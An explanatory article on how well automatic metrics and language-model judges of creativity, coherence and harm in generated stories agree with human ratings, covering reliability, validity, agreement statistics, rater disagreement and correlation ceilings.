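# How well automatic metrics of creativity, coherence and likely harm in generated text match human judgement

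## What would make an automatic metric of text reliable?

An automatic metric of text scores a piece of writing without a person reading it. Researchers use such metrics to compare language models, pick the best of several drafts and weed out poor training data, mainly because human evaluation is slow and expensive. Some metrics are simple arithmetic on word counts, while others use a second language model instructed to grade the text. Either way, the score stands in for the opinion of human readers, so anyone who relies on it needs to know how closely the two agree.

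Here is a short story of the kind that a language model writes on request:

> The clockmaker's daughter stopped taking her pills the week the river froze. Without them she could hear the clocks again, all forty, each a little out of step with the rest. She stopped them one by one until the shop was quiet. In the morning her father found her asleep on the ice, warm as bread, and every clock in the shop showed the right time.

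Readers can disagree about whether a story is creative, coherent or harmful. In a story about a magical clockmaker, one reader will like the forty clocks, while another will have read too many similar stories to find them original. The stopped clocks show the right time, which is either a mistake or the whole point of the ending. A girl also gives up her medication and everything turns out well. Many readers would take that as a fairy-tale device, but some would not want a teenager with a prescription to read it.

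A sum has one correct answer, so a program can mark it. Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) note in *LitBench*, a collection of human preferences between stories, that open-ended narratives have no such ground truth. The nearest substitute is human ratings of the text. Researchers usually combine several ratings into one, by majority vote or averaging, and treat the result, called the gold label, as correct.

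The quality being measured also needs a precise definition. Creativity is a construct, a quality that a metric is meant to measure but nobody can observe directly. The philosopher Margaret Boden analysed it as novelty, surprise and value, whereas the psychologist Mark Runco's standard definition consists of originality and effectiveness. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, drew on both and had raters score eleven qualities, including overall creativity. The clockmaker story, for example, could score well on surprise and badly on originality.

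### Kinds of automatic metric

*AutoMetrics* (2025) draws on a survey of 110 papers that together used 283 different automatic metrics. Nearly all the papers came from 2023 conferences on language generation. Most metrics work in one of a few ways.

Overlap metrics compare a text with a reference, usually a version written by a person. BLEU, from machine translation, and ROUGE, from summarisation, count the words and short phrases that the two texts share. BERTScore replaces exact matching with a comparison of embeddings, lists of numbers that place words of similar meaning close together. Comparing a text with a reference makes some sense where the right output is nearly fixed, as in translation. It makes little sense for stories, because many good stories could be written from the same premise with hardly a phrase in common. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), a study of writing preferences across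 cultures, describes BLEU and ROUGE as failures for open-ended writing. Comparing the story with its premise instead of a reference does not help much either. In *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki (2025) point out that a story has to contain things its premise lacks, and that checking how closely the two correspond does not show whether the new material is any good.

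Text statistics need no reference. They are calculated from the text's own words, syntax, embeddings or token probabilities (a token is a word or a piece of one), and they don't measure quality directly. Perplexity, for example, rises as a text becomes harder for a language model to predict. Other statistics measure how varied the sentences are in meaning, or how often the same grammatical pattern returns. Researchers then interpret a high or low figure as a sign of creativity, but that interpretation needs evidence. Random words, for instance, have high perplexity because they are very hard to predict. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Review*, used several such statistics on 300-word science fiction stories, and they caution that a larger distance from existing fiction sometimes reflects randomness rather than better writing.

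A trained scorer is a model that learns to predict human ratings from examples, and it can do very well when examples are plentiful. *LLM as a Meta-Judge* (2026) gives correlations with human judgement above 0.9 for trained metrics on translation between well-resourced languages, against about 0.4 for word overlap on summaries (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation). Human ratings are expensive, so some developers create artificial ones, for instance by deleting words from a good text and labelling the damaged copy "bad". For stories, Fein and colleagues trained scorers on 43,827 pairs from Reddit in which readers had preferred one story to the other. On 2,480 pairs held back for testing, the best scorers picked the readers' favourite 78% of the time, while random guessing would get 50%. A trained scorer also learns any biases in its labels. *Beyond Correctness* objects that Reddit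 upvotes mix preference with popularity and timing, although Fein and colleagues did try to remove such biases from their test pairs.

Harm classifiers are scorers trained on texts that people have sorted into categories such as threats or encouragement of self-harm. They output the probability that a new text belongs in each category, and whoever runs the classifier chooses the cutoff above which a text is flagged. If the clockmaker story scored 0.3 for dangerous medical advice, a cutoff of 0.25 would flag it and a cutoff of 0.5 would not.

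The remaining kind of metric is the model judge, a language model that receives criteria in ordinary language and rates a text or chooses between texts. It has become popular because it needs no reference texts or training on ratings, and because adding a criterion takes only a new sentence in the prompt.

### How a model judge works

The judge that Tutone and colleagues built for short stories illustrates the whole procedure. They first wrote the criteria, with a short definition of each of their eleven qualities. Surprise, for instance, means that the story takes an unexpected turn or breaks expectations about its topic. They then defined each score on a whole-number scale from 1 to 5, where 5 means clear and unambiguous evidence of the quality, 3 means mixed evidence, and 1 means none. The prompt included the definitions, the scale, the story, an instruction to act as an objective evaluator,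 and rules for awkward cases, such as giving a 3 to a text too short to judge.

The model, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, had to reply in JSON, a format that programs can read, with a score, a justification of at most 30 words and a brief supporting excerpt. A program then parses the reply to find and store the score. This step can go wrong. In the early study *Is ChatGPT a Good NLG Evaluator?* (2023), ChatGPT answered in loose prose, and the researchers extracted the number with a few simple rules. When a reply contains no usable number, someone must decide whether to retry, drop the text or fill in a default, and each choice can shift the averages. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) therefore treats parsing and fallback behaviour as part of a judge's reliability.

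Tutone and colleagues first asked the model for all eleven scores in one reply. The scores moved together too much, so a fluent but derivative story scored much like a rough but inventive one. They switched to a separate request for each quality of each story and ran the process three times, which makes 6,600 requests for 200 stories. Li and colleagues also scored each story three times, on a scale from 0 to 5, and averaged the results. Averaging reduces random variation between runs, but it doesn't correct a consistent bias, such as overrating ornate prose.

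Whole-number scores cause a further problem, which Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) noticed in *G-EVAL*, one of the first widely used judges. A model tends to give many texts the same score, often a 3 on a five-point scale, and these ties hide differences in quality. They instead averaged the possible scores, weighting each by the probability that the model assigns to it. If it gives 3 a probability of 0.5, 4 a probability of 0.4 and 5 a probability of 0.1, the final score is 3 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.4 + 5 × 0.1 = 3.6. GPT-4's probabilities were not available, so they sampled 20 replies and used the frequency of each score. Neither version helps much when a judge gives every text the top score, and the judge that Tutone and colleagues built gave all 100 machine-written stories a 5 for creativity.

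In pairwise choice, the judge reads two stories and picks the better one instead of scoring each on a scale. This forces a distinction where single scores might tie, but it doesn't show how good either story is. It also lets the order of the stories influence the choice. Researchers can convert single scores into preferences too, as *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) did for five judges that had each scored the same 950 creative responses. Any two judges preferred opposite responses in only 2.9% to 8.4% of comparisons for quality, even though their absolute scores differed. The judges were all machines, so this result doesn't show whether people would agree with any of them.

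All these choices are part of the metric, so two papers can both report "fluency by model judge" and have measured rather different things. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) compared how researchers had prompted model judges to rate fluency on the same set of news summaries. The scales ran from 1 to 3, 1 to 5, 1 to 10 or 1 to 100. Some prompts defined fluency, and others left the definition to the model. The original human raters had looked at five summaries side by side, while the model judges saw them one at a time or in pairs.

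### Reliability and validity

In everyday speech, a reliable metric is one that people can depend on. Measurement theory, which comes from the social sciences, splits this into reliability and validity. Reliability is how far repeated or parallel measurements of the same text give the same result. Validity is how far the score measures the construct it is supposed to measure. According to *LLJ Cards* (2026), a guide to using model judges, this requires being able to interpret the score meaningfully in relation to the concept. Chehbouni and colleagues link each property to a kind of error. Random error lowers reliability by making scores vary from run to run, while systematic error lowers validity because it shifts scores in the same direction every time.

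Reliability is easier to quantify than validity. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a coefficient for which 0.7 means that 70% of the variance in scores reflects true differences in quality and 30% is measurement error. Researchers conventionally require at least 0.7. They can compute the coefficient without human ratings, which is convenient but means it cannot show whether the scores match human judgement.

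An automatic judge can be consistent and still be biased. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) had 21 models choose between pairs of answers to the same question, with each pair shown in both orders. Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, was almost perfectly repeatable, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992 out of 1. Yet the share of its verdicts that went to the first answer was 19 percentage points away from 50%. Every answer had appeared equally often in both positions, so the model was responding to position rather than quality when it produced this imbalance.

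*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that a valid judge must pass two tests. Its verdict should hold when an edit leaves the quality being judged unchanged, and it should change when an edit changes that quality. Passing one test doesn't guarantee passing the other. A judge whose verdict never changes, which the paper compares to a thermometer stuck at one reading, passes only the first. In the paper's experiment on scientific claims, human annotators decided which edits made a claim overreach its evidence. With the judges' cutoffs set so that all were similarly steady, verdicts held after about 95% of the edits that didn't matter but changed after only 32% of those that did. These figures may not carry over to stories, but the same tests apply. Renaming a character should leave a story's creativity score unchanged, and ending the story with "it had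 all been a dream" should probably lower it.

As a shortcut to establishing validity, most researchers check whether a metric's scores agree with human ratings. This is reasonable if the human ratings are themselves sound. It also requires a numerical measure of agreement, and there are several, which capture different aspects of agreement.

### Measuring agreement with people

Rank correlation measures how similarly two sets of scores order the same texts, from -1 (exactly reversed) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (the same order). Suppose people give four stories the scores 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a judge gives them 2, 4, 3 and 5, which swaps the middle two. Spearman's rho, an ordinary correlation computed on ranks, is 0.8. Kendall's tau is based on the six possible pairs of stories. The judge orders five pairs the same way people do and one the opposite way, so tau is (5 - 1)/6, or about 0.67.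 Some versions adjust for ties. A story-level correlation compares scores for individual texts, while a system-level correlation compares the average scores of language models, where errors on single stories can cancel out.

A judge that gives the same four stories 2, 3, 4 and 5 gets a perfect 1 on both rank correlations, although every score is a point too high. An intraclass correlation can detect this error. It measures the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the texts, rather than from differences between the raters or leftover noise. In the version for absolute agreement, the extra point lowers the result to 0.77. Li and colleagues used this version to compare their judge with the average of nine student raters, and got 0.58 to 0.65 depending on the criterion. The judge's scores were usually within about a third of a point of the human average, but this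 is weak evidence of agreement because the stories were nearly all alike in quality. The human averages had a standard deviation of only 0.20 to 0.27.

Harm labels are usually yes or no, so they need different measures. Suppose human raters consider 10 of 100 texts harmful, and a classifier flags 20 texts, including 8 of those 10. Its precision, the share of flagged texts that the raters consider harmful, is 8 out of 20, or 40%. Its recall, the share of harmful texts that it flags, is 8 out of 10, or 80%. Its false positive rate, the share of harmless texts that it flags, is 12 out of 90, or about 13%. The classifier and the raters agree on 86 texts, so their raw agreement is 86%.

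Compare a judge that labels every text "safe". It matches the human raters on all 90 harmless texts, so its raw agreement is 90%, higher than that of the classifier, and it has not caught a single harmful text. It is also perfectly repeatable. Cohen's kappa deals with this by subtracting the agreement that one would expect by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if the raters assigned labels at random, each in their own overall proportions. The judge labels every text "safe" and the human raters label 90% of texts "safe", so by chance they would both choose "safe" for 1.0 × 0.9 = 90% of texts and both choose "harmful" for 0 × 0.1 = 0%. Chance agreement is therefore 0.9, the same as the observed agreement, and kappa is (0.9 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.9) = 0. For the classifier, chance agreement is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.74, and kappa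 is (0.86 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or about 0.46.

Precision is undefined for the always-safe judge because it flags no texts, which leaves nothing to divide by. *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) explains that rank correlation is also undefined for any judge with constant output, and recommends reporting such cases as missing, with the counts, instead of silently entering a zero. Kappa can fall to zero or below when one label is very rare, even if the judge makes few mistakes. It also treats both kinds of mistake alike, so a judge that misses harmful texts can get the same kappa as one that flags harmless ones. Rao and Callison-Burch therefore recommend reporting precision and recall alongside kappa or, better, the full table of counts.

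## How consistent are human ratings of stories?

A test of a metric against human ratings is only as good as those ratings, and people who rate stories often disagree. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) collects agreement figures from earlier studies. In one, writing professors, literary agents and trained authors judged 48 short stories on a series of pass/fail tests, with three experts per story. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.66 on theme, about 0.40 on originality and only 0.27 on coherence. Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure that can handle many raters, was 0.12 when crowd workers rated how funny 10,000 texts were, and 0.40 when seven joke writers rated 80.

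Raters agreed fairly well in *RAVEL* (2026), where 36 people with writing expertise scored texts by nine language models. Two people scored each text, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.71. The researchers then asked the five experts who had agreed most with everyone else to re-check all the annotations. This probably made the published scores more uniform, and it may also have removed some minority opinions.

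Agreement also depends on how different the stories are. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) had seven students of English and psychology compare 60 pairs of stories, each pair written by two recent models from the same premise. Alpha averaged 0.070, and two readers picked the same story 53.8% of the time, when chance would give 50%. The same rubric had produced an alpha of about 0.72 on an older collection of stories that varied much more in quality. The change of format may also have lowered agreement, because the earlier raters scored stories on a scale, while the students had to pick a winner even if they had no preference.

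### Careless reading and vague criteria

The best-known evidence of careless rating dates from 2020 and 2021 and comes from crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. In *STORIUM* (2020), these workers had very low agreement even on fluency, and most had not read the context of the passage they were judging. Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, paid workers to rate 200 story fragments of up to 150 words for grammar, coherence, relevance and likability. On average across their experiments, 42% of the ratings came from workers who typically spent under 40 seconds on a task. When the researchers ran the same task on three days with new workers each time, agreement on coherence (alpha) was 0.14, then -0.03, then 0.13.

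It is less clear whether fatigue affected the ratings. Each student in the psychological depth study read 120 stories of 400 to 600 words within a week and answered 360 questions about them. The fastest student took a median of 108 seconds per pair of stories, which would require reading over 500 words a minute even with no time spent on the questions. But the students' pace stayed steady throughout, and leaving out any one of them changed the overall result by only 2 to 4 percentage points.

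Careful readers can still disagree if the criteria are vague. *OpeNLGauge* (2025) lists several definitions of coherence from earlier work, including logical consistency, how much the story "makes sense", and how well its sentences fit together. The clockmaker story would do well on the last of these but might not on logical consistency, since its stopped clocks all show the right time. Surprise has a similar problem. In *The Challenge and Reward of Fair Play in Narrative* (2025), readers found human-written stories much more coherent than generated ones but not clearly more surprising, possibly because a story that makes no sense is surprising too.

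Raters may agree more when their task is more concrete. In *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026), three annotators marked the stages of the plot before rating 200 stories. The reliability of their combined ratings was between 0.36 and 0.67 depending on the criterion, compared with an average of 0.40 in HANNA, an older dataset of rated stories. HANNA used different criteria, though, so the marking step may not explain the difference.

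Readers' beliefs about who wrote a text can also affect how they judge it. In *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026) gave 15 avid readers human and machine translations of the same novels. The readers identified the machine version in 17 of 30 attempts, close to chance, but they tended to prefer whichever version they believed was human. Two readers who guess differently can therefore disagree about a text for reasons unrelated to its quality.

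### Experts and ordinary readers

Karpinska and colleagues also hired English teachers, who rated human-written fragments above those by GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Crowd workers gave the two similar scores unless they saw them side by side. *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluations?* (2023) mixed 200 stories of each kind at random, and three more teachers again preferred the human ones on nearly every criterion. GPT-2 wrote so badly that the teachers' preference might only show that they were paying attention. When the writing is better, differences between raters could more plausibly come from differences in taste.

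Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) suspected in *The Reader is the Metric* that such differences explain why some studies find that language models write better than people and others find the opposite. They combined five public datasets, with 1,471 texts and 101 readers in all.

| Dataset | Texts | Machine / human | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLM | Film synopses of about 80 words | 61 / 61 | 68 business students |
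| HANNA | Short stories from Reddit prompts | 960 / 96 | 10 crowd workers |
| CONFEDERACY | Comic tales of a fight with a pterodactyl | 60 / 5 | 10 creative writing students |
| PRONVSPROMPT | Synopses of about 600 words by GPT-4 and the novelist Patricio Pron | 120 / 60 | 6 literary experts |
| TTCW | Stories from *The New Yorker* and machine versions of their plots | 36 / 12 | 7 critics and writers |

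The business students preferred the machine's text in 57.6% of comparisons. The figure was 23.0% for the writing students, 13.1% for the experts who read Pron, and 2.2% for the critics and writers in TTCW.

Marco and colleagues calculated 17 statistics for every text. Several describe style, such as sentence length, vocabulary, how deeply clauses are nested, the number of different rhetorical devices, and "rhythm" (how much sentence length varies). Others cover readability, how similar neighbouring sentences are in meaning, the spread of topics, and the rise and fall of sentiment. The last, meant to capture originality, is how predictable the text is to a small Llama model.

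They then imagined each reader as adding up these features, with a personal weight on each:

U = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₇x₁₇

Here x₁ to x₁₇ are the features of the text, w₁ to w₁₇ are the reader's weights, and U is how much the reader likes the text. For example, using only two features, the clockmaker story might have 0.2 for rhythm and 0.9 for readability, while a denser story has 0.8 and 0.3. A reader with weights of 0.6 on rhythm and 0.1 on readability gives the clockmaker story 0.21 and the denser story 0.51. A second reader with those weights swapped gives them 0.56 and 0.26, so the two readers prefer different stories although neither has made a mistake.

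Marco and colleagues estimated the real weights indirectly. They summed each reader's ratings of a text into one score, then rescaled the scores so that the reader's least favourite text got 0 and the favourite got 1. They paired texts that the reader had scored differently. For each reader, they trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict the preferred text in a pair from the differences in features. A feature's weight was how much it contributed to the forest's decisions. This weight measures how much a feature matters but not whether the reader wants more or less of it, so they inferred the direction from the texts that readers had liked.

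A clustering algorithm sorted the readers into two groups by their weights, with no information about their backgrounds. Most of the business students and crowd workers were in one group, which Marco and colleagues call surface-focused. These readers put more weight on sentence length, clause depth, vocabulary and readability, and seemed to like elaborate sentences that were still easy to read. Most of the experts were in the other group, the holistic readers, who put more weight on the range of topics, rhythm, rhetorical variety and sentiment. They favoured texts with a more neutral tone overall but larger emotional swings. The creative writing students were split between the groups.

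This account of taste is plausible, but the experts and the lay readers read different texts. GPT-4's synopses were far more cheerful than Pron's, with an average sentiment of 0.78 against 0.05, so anyone who preferred Pron's, for any reason, would seem to care about sentiment. The vocabulary result is also doubtful, because the paper reports negative average lexical diversity for several sets of texts, which is impossible under its own formula, a number of words divided by a number of segments. Marco and colleagues call the line between experts and non-experts approximate and dependent on the dataset.

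*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) makes a cleaner comparison by giving the same texts to 28 writers from leading American graduate programmes and 516 other readers with college degrees. The writers and several language models wrote excerpts in the style of famous authors, and readers chose between a human and a machine excerpt without knowing which was which. When the models worked from a prompt alone, the trained writers strongly preferred the human excerpts and the general readers preferred the machine's. Converted from odds ratios, the results for writing quality show that the trained writers chose the machine excerpt about 27% of the time (odds ratio 0.13) and the general readers about 57% (odds ratio 1.82).

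The trained writers also agreed with each other more than the general readers did, with a kappa of 0.41 on quality against 0.08. They did not always favour human authors. After the researchers had trained a model further on each author's complete works, the writers chose its excerpts 58% of the time and the general readers 70%. However, the trained writers had also written the human excerpts. Nobody judged their own work, but people who learned to write in similar programmes may share a taste that other experts do not.

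A single "human score" therefore depends on who was on the panel. With equal numbers of both groups, readers in the prompt-only condition would choose the machine's writing about 42% of the time, which matches neither group's rate. The overall result would favour human writing if trained writers made up more than roughly a quarter of the panel, and machine writing if they made up less. A metric that matched one panel's ratings perfectly would look biased when compared with the other's.

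### Creativity, enjoyment and the halo

Even a single reader may give different answers to "is it creative?" and "did you enjoy it?". The answers can also be too similar because of the halo effect, in which one good quality raises a rater's scores for all the others. In the fair play study, ratings of coherence and fairness had a correlation of 0.65. The halo effect could explain this, but the two qualities could also occur together in the stories themselves.

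Sathya, Huang and Cheng (2026) tried to separate creativity from enjoyment in *Creativity Is Not Enjoyment*, a short paper in the proceedings of Japan's annual natural language processing conference. They had Gemini 3.0 Pro write 12 stories of 350 to 450 words, combining three topics with four tones. Each tone was meant to bring out one quality: surreal for novelty, melancholic for emotional resonance, witty for craft, and clinical for sticking to the brief. Each of 115 participants read one story and immediately rated its creativity and their enjoyment. They then rated 11 narrower qualities and rated creativity again.

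Ratings of creativity and enjoyment had a correlation of 0.757, so people tended to enjoy the stories they found creative. Sixteen participants found their story creative but not very enjoyable, while only four found it enjoyable but not very creative. The 41 people who raised their creativity score after analysing the story gave it an average enjoyment score of 3.25, compared with 4.74 among the 56 whose creativity score stayed the same.

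The paper also argues that judgements of creativity and enjoyment depend on different qualities, but its evidence is mixed. In the main analysis, emotional impact matters much more for creativity than for enjoyment, but in a simpler model in the appendix, emotional resonance is the strongest predictor of both. In both analyses, novelty predicts creativity and adds little or nothing to enjoyment. The paper reports almost no correlation between the 11 weights for creativity and the 11 for enjoyment, but with so few weights, the true correlation could easily be as high as 0.5.

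The study's ratings may also show a halo effect. The melancholic stories scored 5.15 for craft, higher than the witty stories that were meant to excel at it, which scored 4.93. Readers who were moved by a story may have credited its prose as well, although Gemini may simply have written the melancholic stories better.

In the SLM dataset, business students' creativity scores rose with how informative they found a synopsis, but not with how attractive they found it. The students also rated the machine's synopses higher on most qualities, but rated the human-written ones slightly higher on creativity. Using a metric that tracks enjoyment to measure creativity could therefore produce the wrong ranking.

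### The ceiling on a metric's score

Noise in human ratings limits how well any metric can appear to perform. Charles Spearman, after whom Spearman's rho is named, worked out the size of the effect in 1904:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(human reliability × metric reliability)

To see why, write a human rating as H = T + e, where T is the stable part of the rating and e is random error. In the same way, write the metric's score as M = S + d. If the errors are unrelated to each other and to the stable parts, they don't affect how H and M vary together, so Cov(H, M) = Cov(T, S). They do make each set of scores more spread out. Reliability is the stable share of the variance, so Var(H) = Var(T) / R_H and Var(M) = Var(S) / R_M. A correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the variances:

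Corr(H, M) = Cov(T, S) / √(Var(T) × Var(S)) × √(R_H × R_M)

The first part is the true correlation, and the rest is the square root in Spearman's formula.

If human ratings have a reliability of 0.5, even a noise-free metric that measures exactly the right thing can correlate with them at no more than √0.5, or about 0.71. If the metric's reliability is 0.8, the maximum falls to √0.4, or about 0.63. An observed correlation of 0.5 is better than it looks when the maximum is 0.71. The ratings in *Retell, Reward, Repeat* imply maximums from 0.60 to 0.82, depending on the criterion.

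Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, derives the same ceiling for datasets where some items have more ratings than others. The square of the ceiling should equal the correlation between two separate panels rating the same items. Cumlin tested this by splitting the raters of four datasets in half and comparing the predicted correlation with the measured one. The predicted and measured values were 0.734 and 0.728 for film ratings, and 0.798 and 0.801 for speech clips. The worst match was on a second speech dataset, with 0.258 predicted and 0.297 measured. Cumlin recommends at least 50 items with three or more ratings each.

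Adding raters raises the ceiling. If a single rater has reliability r, the average of n raters has reliability nr / (1 + (n − 1)r). With r = 0.25, three raters give a reliability of 0.5, as in the example above. Ten raters give a reliability of 0.77 and a ceiling of 0.88, and thirty give a reliability of 0.91 and a ceiling of 0.95.

The ceiling for a metric is higher than the performance of a typical human. *LitArc-Bench* (2026) compared each reader's account of how the emotions in a text rise and fall with the average of the other readers. The typical correlation was 0.516 for how pleasant the emotion was and 0.274 for how intense it was. A good metric can easily beat these figures because one reader's score contains a lot of noise. If two readers' scores correlate at r = 0.25, a typical reader's correlation with the average of nine others is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.43, while a perfect metric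 would reach 0.87, so a metric that "agrees as well as a human" may have reached only half the possible correlation.

The same formula would raise the correlation between creativity and enjoyment in the study by Sathya and colleagues from 0.757 to about 0.95 (0.757 / 0.8) if both ratings had a reliability of 0.8, which is only a guess. A correlation that high would suggest that the two ratings measure nearly the same thing. However, the same person gave both ratings within moments, so a good mood or a generous use of the scale could have raised both. In that case the corrected figure would be too high, because the formula assumes that the errors in the two ratings are unrelated.

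### Noise and taste

The usual reliability formulas count all disagreement as error. Cumlin's account of rating noise, for example, includes personal taste along with the time of day and when the rater last ate. Asking more people will cancel out a misjudgement caused by hunger, but when a reader dislikes fairy tales, it will only make the average steadier, and the difference in taste will remain.

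Suppose the variance in ratings has three parts: 1 unit from differences between stories that all readers recognise, 2 from stable personal taste, and 1 from random noise. Two readers share only the first part, so the correlation between their ratings is 1/4. If one reader rates the same stories again after forgetting the first scores, the two sets of ratings also share that reader's taste, and the correlation is 3/4. If the remaining 3 units were all noise instead, the correlation would be 1/4 both between two readers and between one reader's first and second ratings.

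In both cases the average of thirty readers' ratings has a reliability of 0.91, so a standard reliability report would be the same for both. A metric of general quality can also reach the same maximum correlation with a single reader's ratings in either case, √0.25, or 0.5. But a metric designed around that reader's taste could reach √0.75, or 0.87, in the first case and only 0.5 in the second.

Researchers rarely ask people to rate the same stories twice, so they look for patterns in the disagreement. *ARGUS* (2026) asked annotators whether online comments told a story, then sorted the annotators into two groups by how often they agreed with each other. Kappa was 0.40 overall, and 0.50 and 0.61 within the groups. The higher agreement within groups is consistent with stable perspectives, but grouping people by agreement raises it even if the disagreement is random. The psychological depth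 study found that some students' overall choices followed engagement and authenticity while others gave weight to all five qualities, though seven readers are too few to establish types. Repeat ratings would show more directly whether people's perspectives are stable, both for stories and for harm, where people may disagree about what is acceptable as well as about what they like.

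## Do automatic metrics track human judgements of creativity?

In most tests, text statistics correlate only weakly with how creative readers find a story, and model judges do somewhat better. Either kind of metric can look far better or far worse when a test mixes human and machine stories, because the result then depends mainly on whether readers preferred the human stories or the machine ones.

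### What the text statistics compute

The Creativity Index measures how much of a text repeats wording that already exists on the web. A program searches a huge collection of web pages for phrases that match the story word for word. For each phrase length L, it calculates U_L, the share of the story's words that belong to no matching phrase of L words or more. Tutone and colleagues searched about 1.4 trillion tokens of text and added up the shares for lengths from 5 to 12:

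CI = U₅ + U₆ + … + U₁₂

Here are two passages made from the same 13 words:

> At the end of the day she went home and wound the clock.

> Clock the wound day home of and she at the end went the.

Suppose the longest phrase that the first passage shares with the web is "at the end of the day she went home", which has nine words, and no other phrase of five or more words matches. For lengths 5 to 9, only the last four words are unique, so the share of unique words is 4/13, or 0.31, at each length. For lengths 10 to 12, nothing matches, so the share is 1. The index is 5 × 0.31 + 3 × 1, or about 4.5 out of 8. The second passage is gibberish, so no five-word stretch of it is likely to appear on the web, and it gets the full 8.

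Perplexity also favours the gibberish. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities that a language model gave to each token before seeing it, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

If a model assigns each token in a text a probability of 1/4, the text has a perplexity of 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. If each probability were 1/5,000, the perplexity would be 5,000.

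Expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams, or EAD, measures variety of vocabulary. In the version for single words, it divides the number of different words in a text by the number expected if someone drew the same quantity of words at random from a vocabulary of V words. The chance that C random draws all miss a particular word is ((V − 1)/V)^C, so the expected number of different words is

E = V × (1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C)

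With a vocabulary of 50,000, E for a 13-word passage is almost exactly 13. Both passages contain 11 different words, so both score 11/13, or 0.85. Word order doesn't affect the score.

Sentence-embedding diversity measures how much the sentences in a story differ in meaning. A model turns each sentence into a vector, called an embedding, and each pair of embeddings is given a cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and near 0 when the sentences are unrelated. The diversity score is 1 minus the average similarity, so a story whose three pairs of sentences have similarities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 scores 0.5. Three sentences about a frozen river, a tax return and a penguin would probably score higher, even if nothing connected them.

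Syntactic-template scores measure how repetitive a text's grammar is, regardless of its words. A program replaces each word with a part-of-speech tag, so "the old clock stopped" becomes determiner, adjective, noun, verb. It then measures repetition in three ways. The compression ratio is the size of the tag sequence divided by its size after file compression, and repetitive sequences shrink more. The template rate is the share of words that fall inside a common pattern. Templates per token is the average number of common patterns each word belongs to. High values on all three mean repetitive grammar, so a researcher who equates creativity with variety would expect creative stories to score low.

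### Novel phrases and creative phrases

The scrambled passage is an extreme case, but milder versions of the problem occur in real fiction. For *Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025), 26 professional writers read short passages closely and rated individual phrases. In the main study, half the passages came from *The New Yorker* and half from two open language models, OLMo and OLMo 2. A phrase counted as creative only if it made sense by itself, fitted its context and seemed novel.

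The researchers then measured how rare each phrase's word sequences were in the models' training data. An increase of one standard deviation in rarity nearly doubled the odds that a writer would find the phrase creative (odds ratio 1.96). Yet in about 91% of their ratings of the rarest quarter of phrases, writers did not call the phrase creative. This figure sounds worse than it is. Writers called only 7% of all the rated phrases novel, so even a perfect metric would fill its top quarter mostly with phrases they did not consider novel.

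About a quarter of the phrases that writers found creative had below-average rarity. One was "Even when you're here, you're not here", which uses only ordinary words and depends on its context for its effect. In a smaller follow-up test, GPT-5 wrote of "a whisper that embarrassed the chairs". The phrase scored as very rare, but a writer judged that it did not fit the passage.

In the passages by OLMo 2, the rarer a phrase was, the less likely it was to fit its context. The human passages showed no such relation. A developer who trained a model like OLMo 2 to maximise rare phrasing might therefore get more nonsense along with the originality.

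### Two hundred stories and seven statistics

Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi tested the statistics on whole stories. They picked 100 human stories at random from Reddit's WritingPrompts forum, where users write fiction in response to a premise. They gave another 100 premises from the forum to GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Large 3, each of which wrote 20 stories of 200 to 500 words. Readers rated the stories on the study's eleven qualities without knowing who wrote them.

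Most of the 77 correlations between the seven statistics and eleven qualities were between −0.2 and 0.2. The Creativity Index had a correlation of 0.07 with creativity and at most 0.11 with any other quality. Perplexity had weak negative correlations with nearly every quality, the strongest with effectiveness (−0.23), so readers slightly preferred predictable prose. The largest positive correlation was 0.29, between the compression ratio and elaboration (richness of detail), so readers tended to give higher marks for detail to stories with more repetitive grammar.

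These correlations are weak, but −0.23 and 0.29 are probably not due to chance, which would rarely produce a correlation beyond about ±0.14 with 200 stories. With the same margin of error, the true correlation for the Creativity Index could be anywhere from about −0.07 to 0.21.

Noise in the ratings could hide a modest relationship here, but not a strong one. The study collected 441 ratings from 115 people, an average of 2.2 per story, and each person rated fewer than four stories on average. One generous reader could therefore raise a story's score a lot. If a single rating had a reliability of 0.25, as in the earlier example, the highest possible correlation would be about 0.65. Correcting for this noise would raise the correlation of 0.07 to only 0.11, and the upper end of its range to about 0.32.

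Spearman's rho can also miss a real relationship, because it measures only how consistently one variable rises or falls as the other rises. Tutone and colleagues expect good stories to have moderate embedding diversity, since a low score means repetition and a high one means chaos. If readers prefer moderate diversity, rho could be zero even if diversity predicted their ratings. Plotting ratings against diversity, or fitting a curve, would test this.

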